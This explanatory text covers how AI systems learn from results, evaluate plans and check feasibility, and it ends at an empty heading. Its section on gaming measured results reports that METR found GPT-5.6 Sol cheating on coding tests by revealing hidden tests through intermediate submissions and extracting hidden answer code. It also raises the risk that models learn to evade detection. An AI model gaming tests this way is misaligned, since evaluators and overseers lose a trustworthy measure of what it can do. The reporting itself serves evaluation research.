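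GPT-5 deserves credit for only part of the 40% saving. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost, and the new mixtures used less of both. Based on the paper's figures, this reduction accounts for about five sixths of the saving per litre. The methods section gives one standard amount of each for all the mixtures, so GPT-5 probably did not choose those amounts. If the yield had stayed the same, using less extract and DNA would alone have lowered the cost from $698 to about $560 per gram. The rest of the saving came from a higher yield and cheaper chemicals. GPT-5's choices affected both, but people had also improved the extract. The $698 figure came from another laboratory's published results, so the comparison does not show how the old recipe would have done with Ginkgo's materials.

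People also wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and tested the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes. Those tests guarded against the optimizer's curse when choosing among thousands of mixtures. They showed that results in the small wells used for the search poorly predicted results in the tubes. Of the six finalists, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells, and the one with the highest yield in the wells had the second-lowest in tubes.

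OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the team demonstrated the result on only one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced six in amounts that a standard laboratory test could show clearly. The study is still good evidence that an AI system can propose useful experiments and work from their results. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors, one caused by a unit conversion mistake.

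### Delay, noise and credit

The laboratory could measure a mixture within about a day, but a forecast may take months to resolve. Training on past questions avoids the wait, but developers can use only questions about events that happened after the model's training data ends. Lee and colleagues warn that those events may all come from one unusual period, so a model that learns from questions about an economic boom may forecast badly in a recession.

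One suggestion is to train models on older facts that they remember poorly, such as which of two research ideas did better. In one study, a model trained on 7,000 such pairs then picked the winner in 77% of newer pairs. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of training improves forecasting in general. Another option is to reward an early forecast before the event resolves, based on how close it is to a later market price.

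A single outcome is weak evidence of an event's true probability because outcomes are noisy. An event with a 70% chance either happens or doesn't, so its outcome is at least 30 percentage points from the true probability. If market prices for a certain kind of event were consistently wrong by 5 points, it would take about 84 similar events for the average outcome to be as close to the truth as the price. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend learning more from prices when similar events are rare, as with presidential elections, and more from outcomes when they are common.

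Even a reliable result doesn't show which decision caused it, which researchers call the *credit assignment* problem. *Future-as-Label* applies a single reward at the end to every word of the model's answer. If an answer combines a sensible estimate of how often similar events happen with a misread headline, a good result reinforces both. Training can separate them only over many answers, because sensible estimates appear more often in forecasts that score well.

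The problem is worse when a decision's benefit comes much later. One version of AlphaBet kept a notebook from one forecast date to the next, but training rewarded each date separately, so the step that wrote a note got no reward if the note improved a forecast weeks later. This version scored 0.630, slightly worse than the 0.626 without the notebook, and Ye and colleagues think the missing reward may be why.

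People face the same problem when they interpret an experiment. In the fourth round of the protein study, costs fell sharply after the team improved the materials, supplied the published recipe and gave GPT-5 new tools. Because these changes came at about the same time, it's impossible to tell from the results how much each one contributed.

### Rewarding results or sound steps

Poor reasoning can earn a good reward by luck. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. One forecaster weighs the evidence and says 80%, while another carelessly says 95%. The careless forecaster gets the better score four times in five, but is worse on average, with a Brier score of 0.183 compared with 0.160. The careful forecaster's lead takes about 114 independent questions like this to reach two standard errors.

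Lee and colleagues argue that flawed reasoning can produce a correct forecast, whereas in mathematics it rarely leads to the right answer. They propose adding a *process reward*, which depends on the reasoning steps rather than the result. An AI judge could grade the reasoning, or the model could answer related questions, such as whether a candidate will lead the October polls as well as whether that candidate will win.

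A process reward arrives at once and can identify the step that went wrong, but it is only as reliable as the judge. *Future-as-Label* points out that an AI judge usually sees the same information as the forecaster, so its rating adds no new facts about the world. The protein study provides a small test of such a judge. In the first three rounds, another language model, playing a senior scientist, graded GPT-5's designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low grades, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, which used no grades. Smith and colleagues could not establish whether the grades helped.

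Process checks work better on things that a program can verify, such as whether a design fits the equipment. The validation program in the protein study caught nearly all the impossible designs before they used up any materials. It could not predict which of the feasible designs would produce protein cheaply, so the team needed experiments to find out.

### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They think human-written data limits a system to what people already know, whereas an agent's own experience becomes more useful as the agent improves. They predict that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*). According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience'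 Upon Us?*, their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by practising with a program that checks proofs.

That example avoids most of the difficulties of learning from real-world outcomes. A proof checker returns a result quickly, and the result does not depend on luck. An agent running a business gets slower and noisier feedback, and a bad experiment costs it money.

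In the blog post *Entry #3*, Sans accuses Silver and Sutton of using speculative language and passing over known technical problems. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a more sympathetic blog post, agrees that systems need contact with real results but argues that an account based on reward leaves out how much people learn from one another through language.

The studies in this section support both the argument for experience and that last objection. Training on outcomes improved forecasts, and thousands of experiments produced mixtures that nobody had published. But all of these systems began with a model trained on human writing. GPT-5's largest improvement came in the first round in which it could read the paper on the best existing recipe, though other changes made at the same time may also have helped. In the reported comparisons with a market, no trained forecaster was as accurate as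 the market, which combines many people's judgements.

### Gaming the measured result

A system that learns from a measured result may find ways to improve the measurement without doing the job. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Soviet factories had the same problem with output targets. For an AI system, the target is often a set of tests that its code must pass. Code that passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests earns the same reward as code that works.

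In June 2026, this problem prevented METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, from measuring the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

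METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
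|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if evaluators exclude those three tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

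Each rule also has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the general trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

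Punishing the cheating that evaluators detect could train a model to cheat in ways they miss. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It credits OpenAI with not training the model on the content of its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

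## Measuring what a plan changes

A plan can appear to succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with it. Suppose the bread shop lets a new AI system set its prices in December, and profit rises from $50 a day to $58. A rival bakery closed that month, and the shop would have made $62 a day with its old prices. The AI system's prices therefore reduced profit by $4 a day, even though profit rose after the change.

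To judge the plan, the shopkeeper needs to know what the shop would have earned on the same days without it, which nobody can observe. The previous month is a poor substitute because shopkeepers tend to try a new system after a bad month, and a better month usually follows an exceptionally bad one whatever anyone does. Researchers estimate those earnings either from old records or by running the old and new plans side by side.

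### Testing a new plan on old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would have done from records made under an old one. It relies on the old policy having sometimes taken the action that the new one would choose. In the set-up of *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016), each record holds a situation x, the action a that the old policy took, and the reward r that followed. The old policy had a probability μ(a|x) of taking that action, and the new policy has a probability π(a|x). Over n records, the *inverse propensity* estimate of the new policy's average reward is

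V = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r

Suppose the shop's old system charged $2.50 on a random 10% of days and $3 on the rest, and the shop wants to estimate its average daily profit if it charged $2.50 every day. Days at $3 get a weight of 0 because the new policy would never charge $3. Days at $2.50 get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. If 1,000 days of records include 100 at $2.50, and profit on those 100 days averaged $35, the estimate is 100 × 10 × $35 / 1,000 = $35.

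The estimate is right on average but noisy. If the old system had by chance charged $2.50 on 110 days, the formula would give $38.50, even though those days earned $35 on average. If daily profit has a standard deviation of $15, the standard error of the estimate is about $3.60, compared with $1.50 for a simple average of 100 matching days. The simple average is safe here only because the old system was equally likely to cut the price on any day. If it had cut the price more often on Saturdays, a simple average would include too many Saturdays, and the weights would correct for that.

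Noise becomes a much bigger problem when a plan has several steps. If the old system took the new plan's action 10% of the time at each of three steps, only about 1 record in 1,000 matches the whole plan, and that record gets a weight of 1,000. Ten thousand records would contain about ten useful ones. Even if the old system took the plan's action half the time at each step, only about one record in a million would match a 20-step plan. Old records are much better for testing a single choice, such as a price or a search ranking, than an agent that works through a long task.

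### Untried actions and unrecorded causes

If the old policy never took an action, as in a shop that has only ever charged $3, the formula has nothing to weight.

One solution is to randomize some of the system's choices before the data is needed. *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011) describes a commercial search engine that shuffled its top four results for a small share of its traffic. Four results can appear in 24 orders, so if every order is equally likely, the order chosen by any new ranking rule will match the one users saw in about one search in 24. The experiment collected 61,904 searches for recent pages, which would leave roughly 2,600 matches for each rule. The researchers shuffled only four results to limit the harm to users. Shuffling ten would have produced more than 3.6 million orders and almost no matches.

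Records can also mislead when the old decisions depended on something nobody wrote down. Suppose the shopkeeper always stocks 40 loaves and cuts the price to $2.50 only when a coach party is due. On those days the shop sells all 40 and makes $60. On ordinary days it charges $3, sells 30 and makes $50. In the records, the price cut appears to add $10. But the coach party would have bought 40 loaves at $3 too, for a profit of $80, so the cut loses $20 each time.

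Recording the coach parties would reveal this mistake but not correct it, because the shop never charged $3 on a day when one came. To correct it, the shop would need records of some coach days at each price.

### Combining records with a model

A model of rewards can fill some of the gaps. The *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses the records to correct it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the formula for a single decision as

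V = V̂(x) + ρ · (r − R̂(x, a))

R̂(x, a) is the model's predicted reward for an action, V̂(x) is the average predicted reward under the new policy, and ρ is the weight from the inverse propensity formula. The shop averages the result over all its records.

Suppose the shop's model predicts a profit of $60 at a price of $2.50, when the true average is $35. On the days when the shop charged $2.50, the model's predictions were $25 too high on average. The weighted correction is therefore about −$25, which brings the estimate to about $35. The standard error over 1,000 records is $2.80, down from $3.60. With a better model that predicts $40, the standard error falls to about $1.60.

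According to *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), the estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities or the reward model is accurate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) also analyses the more realistic case where both are somewhat wrong. Suppose the shop's records put the old system's rate of price cuts at 12.5%, when the true rate was 10%. Each matching day then gets a weight of 8 instead of 10. Inverse propensity weighting alone gives $28, which is $7 too low. The model alone is $25 too high. The doubly robust estimate is $40, which is $5 too high, because the correction from the records removes only 80% of the model's error.

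The method can't correct the estimate for an action that the old policy never took, because that estimate is just the model's prediction. It also doesn't reveal the coach party. The evaluation needs records that nobody used to choose the new policy, because of the optimizer's curse. A shop can avoid that problem by choosing its pricing rule on one part of the data and evaluating it on another.

### From shadow running to a live trial

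*Shadow running* is a cautious first step towards trying a new system in practice. The system receives live data and makes decisions, but nobody carries them out. The shop could run the system this way for a month and find that it crashes on public holidays or that it once tried to order 4,000 loaves. But the shop would not learn how customers respond to the new system's prices, because customers never see those prices.

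A *randomised trial* measures that response. The shop tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to charge $3 or $2.50. Over enough days, coach parties affect the averages at both prices about equally, and so do causes that nobody has thought of. This is the main advantage over old records.

Randomly choosing a treatment for each period of time is useful when everyone must receive the same treatment at once. *Personalized Search* (2015) describes a trial on the document server at CERN, the European physics laboratory. For two months, the server switched at random every ten minutes among six settings for how strongly a new ranking method affected search results. The researchers measured how far down the list people scrolled before clicking, assuming that people clicked only on relevant items. Two months at that pace gives about 1,400 periods for each setting.

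Switching between plans too quickly can distort the comparison, because the effects of one plan carry over into the next period. Someone who sees a bad ranking just before a switch may still be searching after it, and a customer who buys two cheap loaves on Monday may buy none on Tuesday. Longer periods reduce this carry-over but leave fewer periods to compare. A company with many branches can randomise by place instead, giving some towns the new plan and others the old one. Towns differ more from one another than days do, so it helps to pair similar towns before randomising.

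*Staged release* limits the damage if the plan is bad. A company might give the new system to 1% of customers, then 5%, then 25%, then everyone, with written rules about when to stop. The first customers should be a random sample, because volunteers tend to be keener on new products and their results may not hold for other customers.

The stopping rules must account for repeated checking, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If a plan has no effect, and the company tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, it has about a 14% chance of finding one at some point. With ten batches, the chance is about 19%. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five checks brings the overall chance back to 5%. A company may reasonably require less evidence to stop a plan for harm than to declare it a success, since an unnecessary pause usually does less damage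 than a bad launch.

### How many people a trial needs

A small improvement takes a very large trial to detect. Suppose a fraction p of customers buy something under the old plan, and the company wants to detect a change of d. The number of people it needs in each group is about

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

The difference in rates between two groups of n people each has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/n. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7, which statisticians round to 16.

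To detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.1%, the company needs 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² = 760,000 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% requires only 7,600 per group, because a change ten times as large needs a hundredth of the people. A staged release that begins with 10,000 people on the new plan and 10,000 on the old one can reliably detect only changes of about 0.9 percentage points or more, so it may detect a disastrous drop but will miss a fall from 5.0% to 4.8%.

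When results are amounts of money, the variance of a single result replaces p(1 − p). The bread shop's price cut loses $15 a day, and with a standard deviation of $15, the shop needs 16 days at each price to detect that loss. To detect a difference of $2 a day, it would need 900 days at each price, or about five years of trading in total. Tastes, rents and rival shops will all have changed by then. Small businesses often can't measure whether a modest improvement is real, including one suggested by an AI system.

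### When one group affects the other

Comparing a treated group with an untreated one measures a treatment's effect only if the treatment doesn't also affect the untreated group. Suppose one owner has two bakeries on the same street, each selling 30 loaves a day. To test a lower price, the owner cuts it at one bakery, and ten customers switch to that bakery from the other. It now sells 40 loaves and the other sells 20. The trial shows a difference of 20 loaves, but total sales haven't changed. If the owner cuts the price at both bakeries, each will sell 30 loaves again, at the lower price.

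Statisticians call this *interference*, and it's common wherever people compete for the same stock, drivers or advertising space. The usual remedy is to randomise larger units that have little contact with each other, such as whole towns. That leaves fewer units, so the trial is less precise.

Separating the groups in software can also help. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* reports a 45-day trial, on a website of jokes and quotations, of whether to rank unseen items higher. The site randomly assigned each new visitor to one of two groups and ranked items by their popularity within that group. If the groups had shared one ranking, an item discovered by one would have risen for the other too, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

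### More code, few more releases

A sound comparison can still mislead if it measures the wrong result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It measured the effect of AI coding tools at several stages, from writing lines of code to releasing finished software. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

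| What the researchers counted | Amount after adopting the tools, relative to no tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, had grown overall since mid-2025. But their total use in the first three months after launch, measured by downloads or ratings, had not increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. Either the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

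The researchers attribute the falling numbers to a bottleneck. People still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release, so more code is of limited use without more of that work. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between code and human effort, meaning one is a poor replacement for the other. In their model, if a 1% increase in the work arriving from one stage at first raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, even an unlimited supply of that work raises output by only 26%.

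Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so this was not a randomised trial. Someone about to start a busy project may be more likely to adopt a tool. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They found no difference in trend between the two groups before adoption. As a check, they also repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI. Anything else that made developers more active from one year to the next could still be mistaken for an effect of AI.

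Randomised trials of these tools have had mixed results. The paper cites field experiments in which autocomplete raised productivity by about 26%, compared with its own estimate of about 40% for commits, and a 2025 trial in which agents made experienced developers 19% slower. The paper doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, and its only evidence about quality is how much people used the apps. But the fall from 180% to 30% is large enough that a company judging AI tools by lines of code or commits would probably overestimate their value.

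### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecast can change the result it predicts, an effect called *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The effect can also make a forecast look wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that a forecast of a severe epidemic may prompt public health measures that prevent the epidemic.

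Developers often respond to forecast errors by retraining the model on the latest results. Whether this reduces the errors depends on how strongly people react to the forecasts. Suppose the outcome is 10 + b × forecast, where b is the strength of that reaction, and each new forecast equals the last outcome.

| Round | Forecast, b = 0.5 | Outcome, b = 0.5 | Forecast, b = −1.5 | Outcome, b = −1.5 |
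|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 0.63 | 9.06 |

With b = 0.5, the forecast settles at 20, which produces an outcome of 20. With b = −1.5, a forecast of 4 would be correct, because 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4, but each round of retraining moves the forecast further from 4 and increases the error by half. If the numbers are minutes of delay on a road that drivers avoid when they expect a jam, the delay can't fall below zero. It eventually alternates between ten minutes one day and none the next, and the forecast is wrong every time.

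In this example, retraining converges only if b is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the error measure is smooth and sufficiently curved, and if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing.

Smaller corrections can help. If the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way from the old forecast to the latest outcome, the forecasts for b = −1.5 run 5, 4.5, 4.25 and so on towards 4. Planners who adjust prices in response to shortages can also overcorrect. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that endless cycling is avoided, at least on average, by a broad class of learning methods whose errors, averaged over time, become no worse than those of the best single model in hindsight. The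 stable result may be a mixture of models, so the system may have to choose among several at random.

### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast has a lower error on the outcomes it produces, so retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would have a lower error when each is measured against the outcomes it would itself produce.

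Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% before anyone makes a forecast, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it raises the chance of heads to 75%. Its expected Brier score is 0.1875. But a forecast of about 83% has a better (lower) score, 0.1833, even though the chance of heads is then only about 77%. This forecast is less accurate about the probability, but it makes the coin more predictable, which improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

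A system trained to minimise its forecasting error could therefore learn to influence events. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast does not affect the outcome. The gain in this example is small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal forecasts are close together when people respond only weakly to the forecast, again provided the error measure is well behaved.

Accuracy is also little evidence that the result is good for anyone. Suppose a borrower has a 5% chance of default at a low interest rate and a 15% chance at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate whenever its forecast is above 10%. A forecast of either 5% or 15% would then be correct. If the bank starts at 15%, retraining won't move it to 5%, although the borrower would clearly prefer that and the bank might too. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes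 a stable forecast as one that produces data that can never show another forecast would have been better. The bank would have to try the low rate on some borrowers to find out.

The response varies in strength but can be substantial. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising to estimate how much a platform can steer its users. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase from the second position's average of 0.0233. A search engine that predicts which advertisement people will click, and puts that one first, therefore partly causes the clicks it predicted. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a randomised trial that measured such position effects through a browser extension. According to the survey, these measurements give a minimum for the platform's power, provided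 that users don't affect one another.

### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when governments used statistical models to choose policies. In 1976, Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such models describe how people behave under existing policies. When a policy changes, people change their expectations and then their behaviour, so the old model no longer applies.

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Many models implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's simplified economy, sellers see the price of their own product rise but can't immediately tell whether all prices are rising, so they produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose output is 0.5% above normal for each percentage point of unexpected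 inflation, and people expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. If the government aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears, even though the relationship was reliable in the historical data.

This criticism applies even to models that make good short-term forecasts. Lucas pointed out that forecasters of the time kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors, much as developers now retrain a model. The adjustments kept the next forecast accurate but gave no evidence about what would happen under a different policy.

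Lucas also estimated how large the error could be for a tax credit on investment. The standard method assumed that companies would treat the credit as permanent, but companies that expect it to end soon have a reason to buy sooner. He calculated that a credit typically unavailable for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method gives. In an extreme case, where the credit comes often but never lasts, the effect was about seven times as large. He assumed that companies adjust their investment within a year, and acknowledged that slower adjustment would probably reduce these figures.

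The tax credit shows how a randomised trial can mislead too. If a shop cuts the price of coffee for one randomly chosen week, customers may stock up, and the trial will overstate what a permanent cut would sell. If it cuts the price every Friday, customers will eventually learn to wait for Friday. A trial measures the response to the plan as customers understand it at the time. Lucas recommended comparing fixed rules that people know and understand, because only then can anyone hope to predict how people will respond.

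### How much the critique matters in practice

Economists have tested whether people's responses are large enough to spoil a model, and have reached different answers. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, examined US interest rate policy. He simulated an economy in which people look ahead, changed the central bank's rule by about as much as researchers think it changed in reality, and fitted a simple model that ignored expectations to the simulated data. The simple model stayed very stable because the policy changes were fairly modest and had only a weak effect on the relationships in the model. Those relationships shifted considerably in a version where expectations mattered much more than the evidence suggests.

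*The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) describes a similar exercise in which the critique did matter, once the researchers allowed for changes in the size of random shocks. Their simulated economy becomes less predictable when the central bank responds weakly to inflation, so a change in policy alters the size of the shocks as well as people's behaviour. Common tests for a break in a model assume that the shocks stay the same size, so they can miss a real change. The critique can also apply to newer models designed to include expectations. Hurtado, an economist at Spain's central bank, found that a standard model of this kind would have shown marked shifts if economists had used it during the 1970s.

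These studies mostly concern moderate changes to one familiar policy. Rudebusch's result is somewhat reassuring for a planner that makes small, familiar adjustments, but much less so for one that proposes something new, such as changing a shop's prices every hour, because customers have had no chance to learn how to respond.

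## Checking plans against budgets and other limits

A plan is *feasible* if it stays within every limit on money, stock, time and other resources. The bread shop's $40 order failed this test because the till held only $35.

A plan can run out of money partway through even if its total budget covers its total cost, so a checker needs to update the balance after every payment. Suppose a bakery has $100. It must pay $60 for flour on Monday and $60 for butter on Tuesday, and a café will pay it $150 on Friday. The totals show the bakery ending the week with $130, but it has only $40 left on Tuesday and can't pay for the butter.

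Travel plans often fail this way. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports that in TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks for language models, the departure and return days typically take 40–50% of the budget. An agent that divides $1,400 equally over a seven-day trip sets aside $400 for those two days, but they may cost $560 to $700.

Some limits matter only later in a plan. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse in which borrowing relieves a cash shortage now but adds repayments later, and extra stock can raise sales but fills storage space. A checker therefore has to track each resource to the end of the plan, and keep checking during execution because prices change and deliveries arrive late.

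### Sixty loaves and twenty cakes

*Linear programming*, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered, finds the best feasible plan when each unit of a product earns a fixed amount and uses a fixed amount of each resource. Suppose a bakery has the following products and resources.

| | Earnings | Oven-hours | Flour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loaf of bread | $3 | 1 | 1 kg |
| One cake | $5 | 2 | 1 kg |
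| Available | | 100 | 80 kg |

If b is the number of loaves and c the number of cakes, the bakery wants to

maximise 3b + 5c, subject to b + 2c ≤ 100 and b + c ≤ 80

with neither number below zero. Baking only bread uses all the flour and earns $240. Baking only cake fills the oven and earns $250. The best plan is 60 loaves and 20 cakes, which uses up both resources and earns $280.

The *shadow price* of a resource is how much the best possible result would improve with one more unit of it. With one more oven-hour, the bakery could replace a loaf with a cake and earn $2 more. With one more kilogram of flour, it could bake two more loaves and one fewer cake in the same total oven time and earn $1 more. The shadow prices are therefore $2 per oven-hour and $1 per kilogram of flour.

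We can also use these prices to prove that no plan can earn more than $280. At $2 per oven-hour and $1 per kilogram of flour, a loaf uses $3 worth of resources and a cake uses $5 worth, which is what each earns. All the bakery's resources together are worth 100 × $2 + 80 × $1 = $280. The prices hold only within a limited range. Once the bakery has 100 kg of flour, it can fill the oven with bread, so more flour is worth nothing.

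If the stock record is wrong and the bakery has only 70 kg of flour, the plan fails because it needs 80 kg. If the bakers start with the bread, they make 60 loaves, run out of flour after ten cakes, and earn $230. If they weigh the flour first and solve the problem again, the best plan is 40 loaves and 30 cakes, which earns $270. The missing flour alone costs $10, as expected from the shadow price, and finding out too late costs another $40.

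The solver was correct both times. A faster or more capable solver would have returned the same 60 loaves and 20 cakes, because the error was in the stock record.

### A price on overspending

The bakery's costs are known in advance, but a learning agent's spending depends on what it does and what happens next. Researchers often limit the agent's average spending instead. They call this a *constrained Markov decision process*, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem as

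maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the average total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) is its average total cost and d is the limit. When the problem is small and every probability is known, linear programming can solve it, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes.

For larger problems, developers usually turn the limit into a price. They train the agent to maximise the *Lagrangian*

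J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

in which the *multiplier* λ, never below zero, is a charge for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the adjustment: λ rises while the agent spends more than the limit and falls while it spends less.

Suppose an agent running a market stall can spend $200 on advertising and take in $500, or spend nothing and take in $100. Its spending is limited to an average of $100 per run. After each round of training, the developer changes λ by 0.006 for every dollar that average spending is above or below the limit.

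| Round | λ | Agent's choice | Spending | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Advertise | $200 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Advertise | $200 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Advertise | $200 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | Advertise | $200 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | Don't advertise | $0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | Advertise | $200 | 2.4 |

The agent switches whenever λ crosses 2, because at that price the $400 in extra takings equals the charge for spending $200. The budget's shadow price is also 2, since one more dollar of average budget would let the agent advertise in another 0.5% of runs, adding $2 to its average takings. Large swings in λ can make learning unstable, according to *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), so developers may need smaller adjustments than in this example.

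### When the average hides the overspending

The best policy under the stall's limit is to advertise in half the runs, chosen at random. On average, it spends $100 and takes in $300. But half of its runs spend $200, twice the limit, and the other half spend nothing.

Whether this matters depends on how the money is divided. If 1,000 stalls share one account, their total spending averages $100,000 with a standard deviation of about $3,200, so a reserve of $6,500 beyond that average is enough about 98% of the time. If each stall has its own card with $100 on it, half of the runs fail when the agent tries to pay.

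When each run has its own budget, the limit must hold in every run. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) enforces such a limit for web-search agents. It includes the remaining budget in the agent's state and subtracts what each action uses, so the agent can plan around what is left. *Saute RL* (2022) also aims to satisfy limits with probability one rather than on average. A strict limit can reduce income. With a limit of $100 per run, the stall could never advertise, and its average takings would fall from $300 to $100.

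### What a plan checker verifies

Language models can produce plans that sound sensible but contain impossible steps, so researchers often pair them with a program that checks each plan. The program needs a formal description of the task. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that must take a package from Paris to London. In the description, one file lists the possible actions, what each requires and what it changes, and another gives the starting position and the goal.

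The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) works in three steps.

1. It reads each action and checks that it is written correctly.
2. It checks that the current state meets the action's conditions, and updates the state as it goes.
3. After the last action, it checks that the final state meets the goal.

The plan "load the package, drive to London, unload" passes. If the truck drives off first, the loading step fails because the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris.

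A checker can also help improve a plan. In LLM-Modulo, from *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), a language model proposes a plan, several checkers send back the faults they find, and the model tries again. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied this to TravelPlanner and allowed up to ten rounds. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), the language model instead translates a travel request into formal constraints, and a solver searches for a trip that satisfies them all. The researchers also tested this method on requests that no trip could satisfy.

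None of these programs checks whether the description of the task is accurate. If the description lists 80 kg of flour, a checker will pass the plan for 60 loaves and 20 cakes even if the storeroom holds only 70 kg. LLM-Modulo also allows the language model to help write the description, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both the plan and the test. If two travellers ask for a trip at $1,000 each and the model writes down a total of $1,000, the solver may correctly report that the trip is impossible within that budget. Someone has to compare the description with the request and with the real stock.

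### How well language models plan within limits

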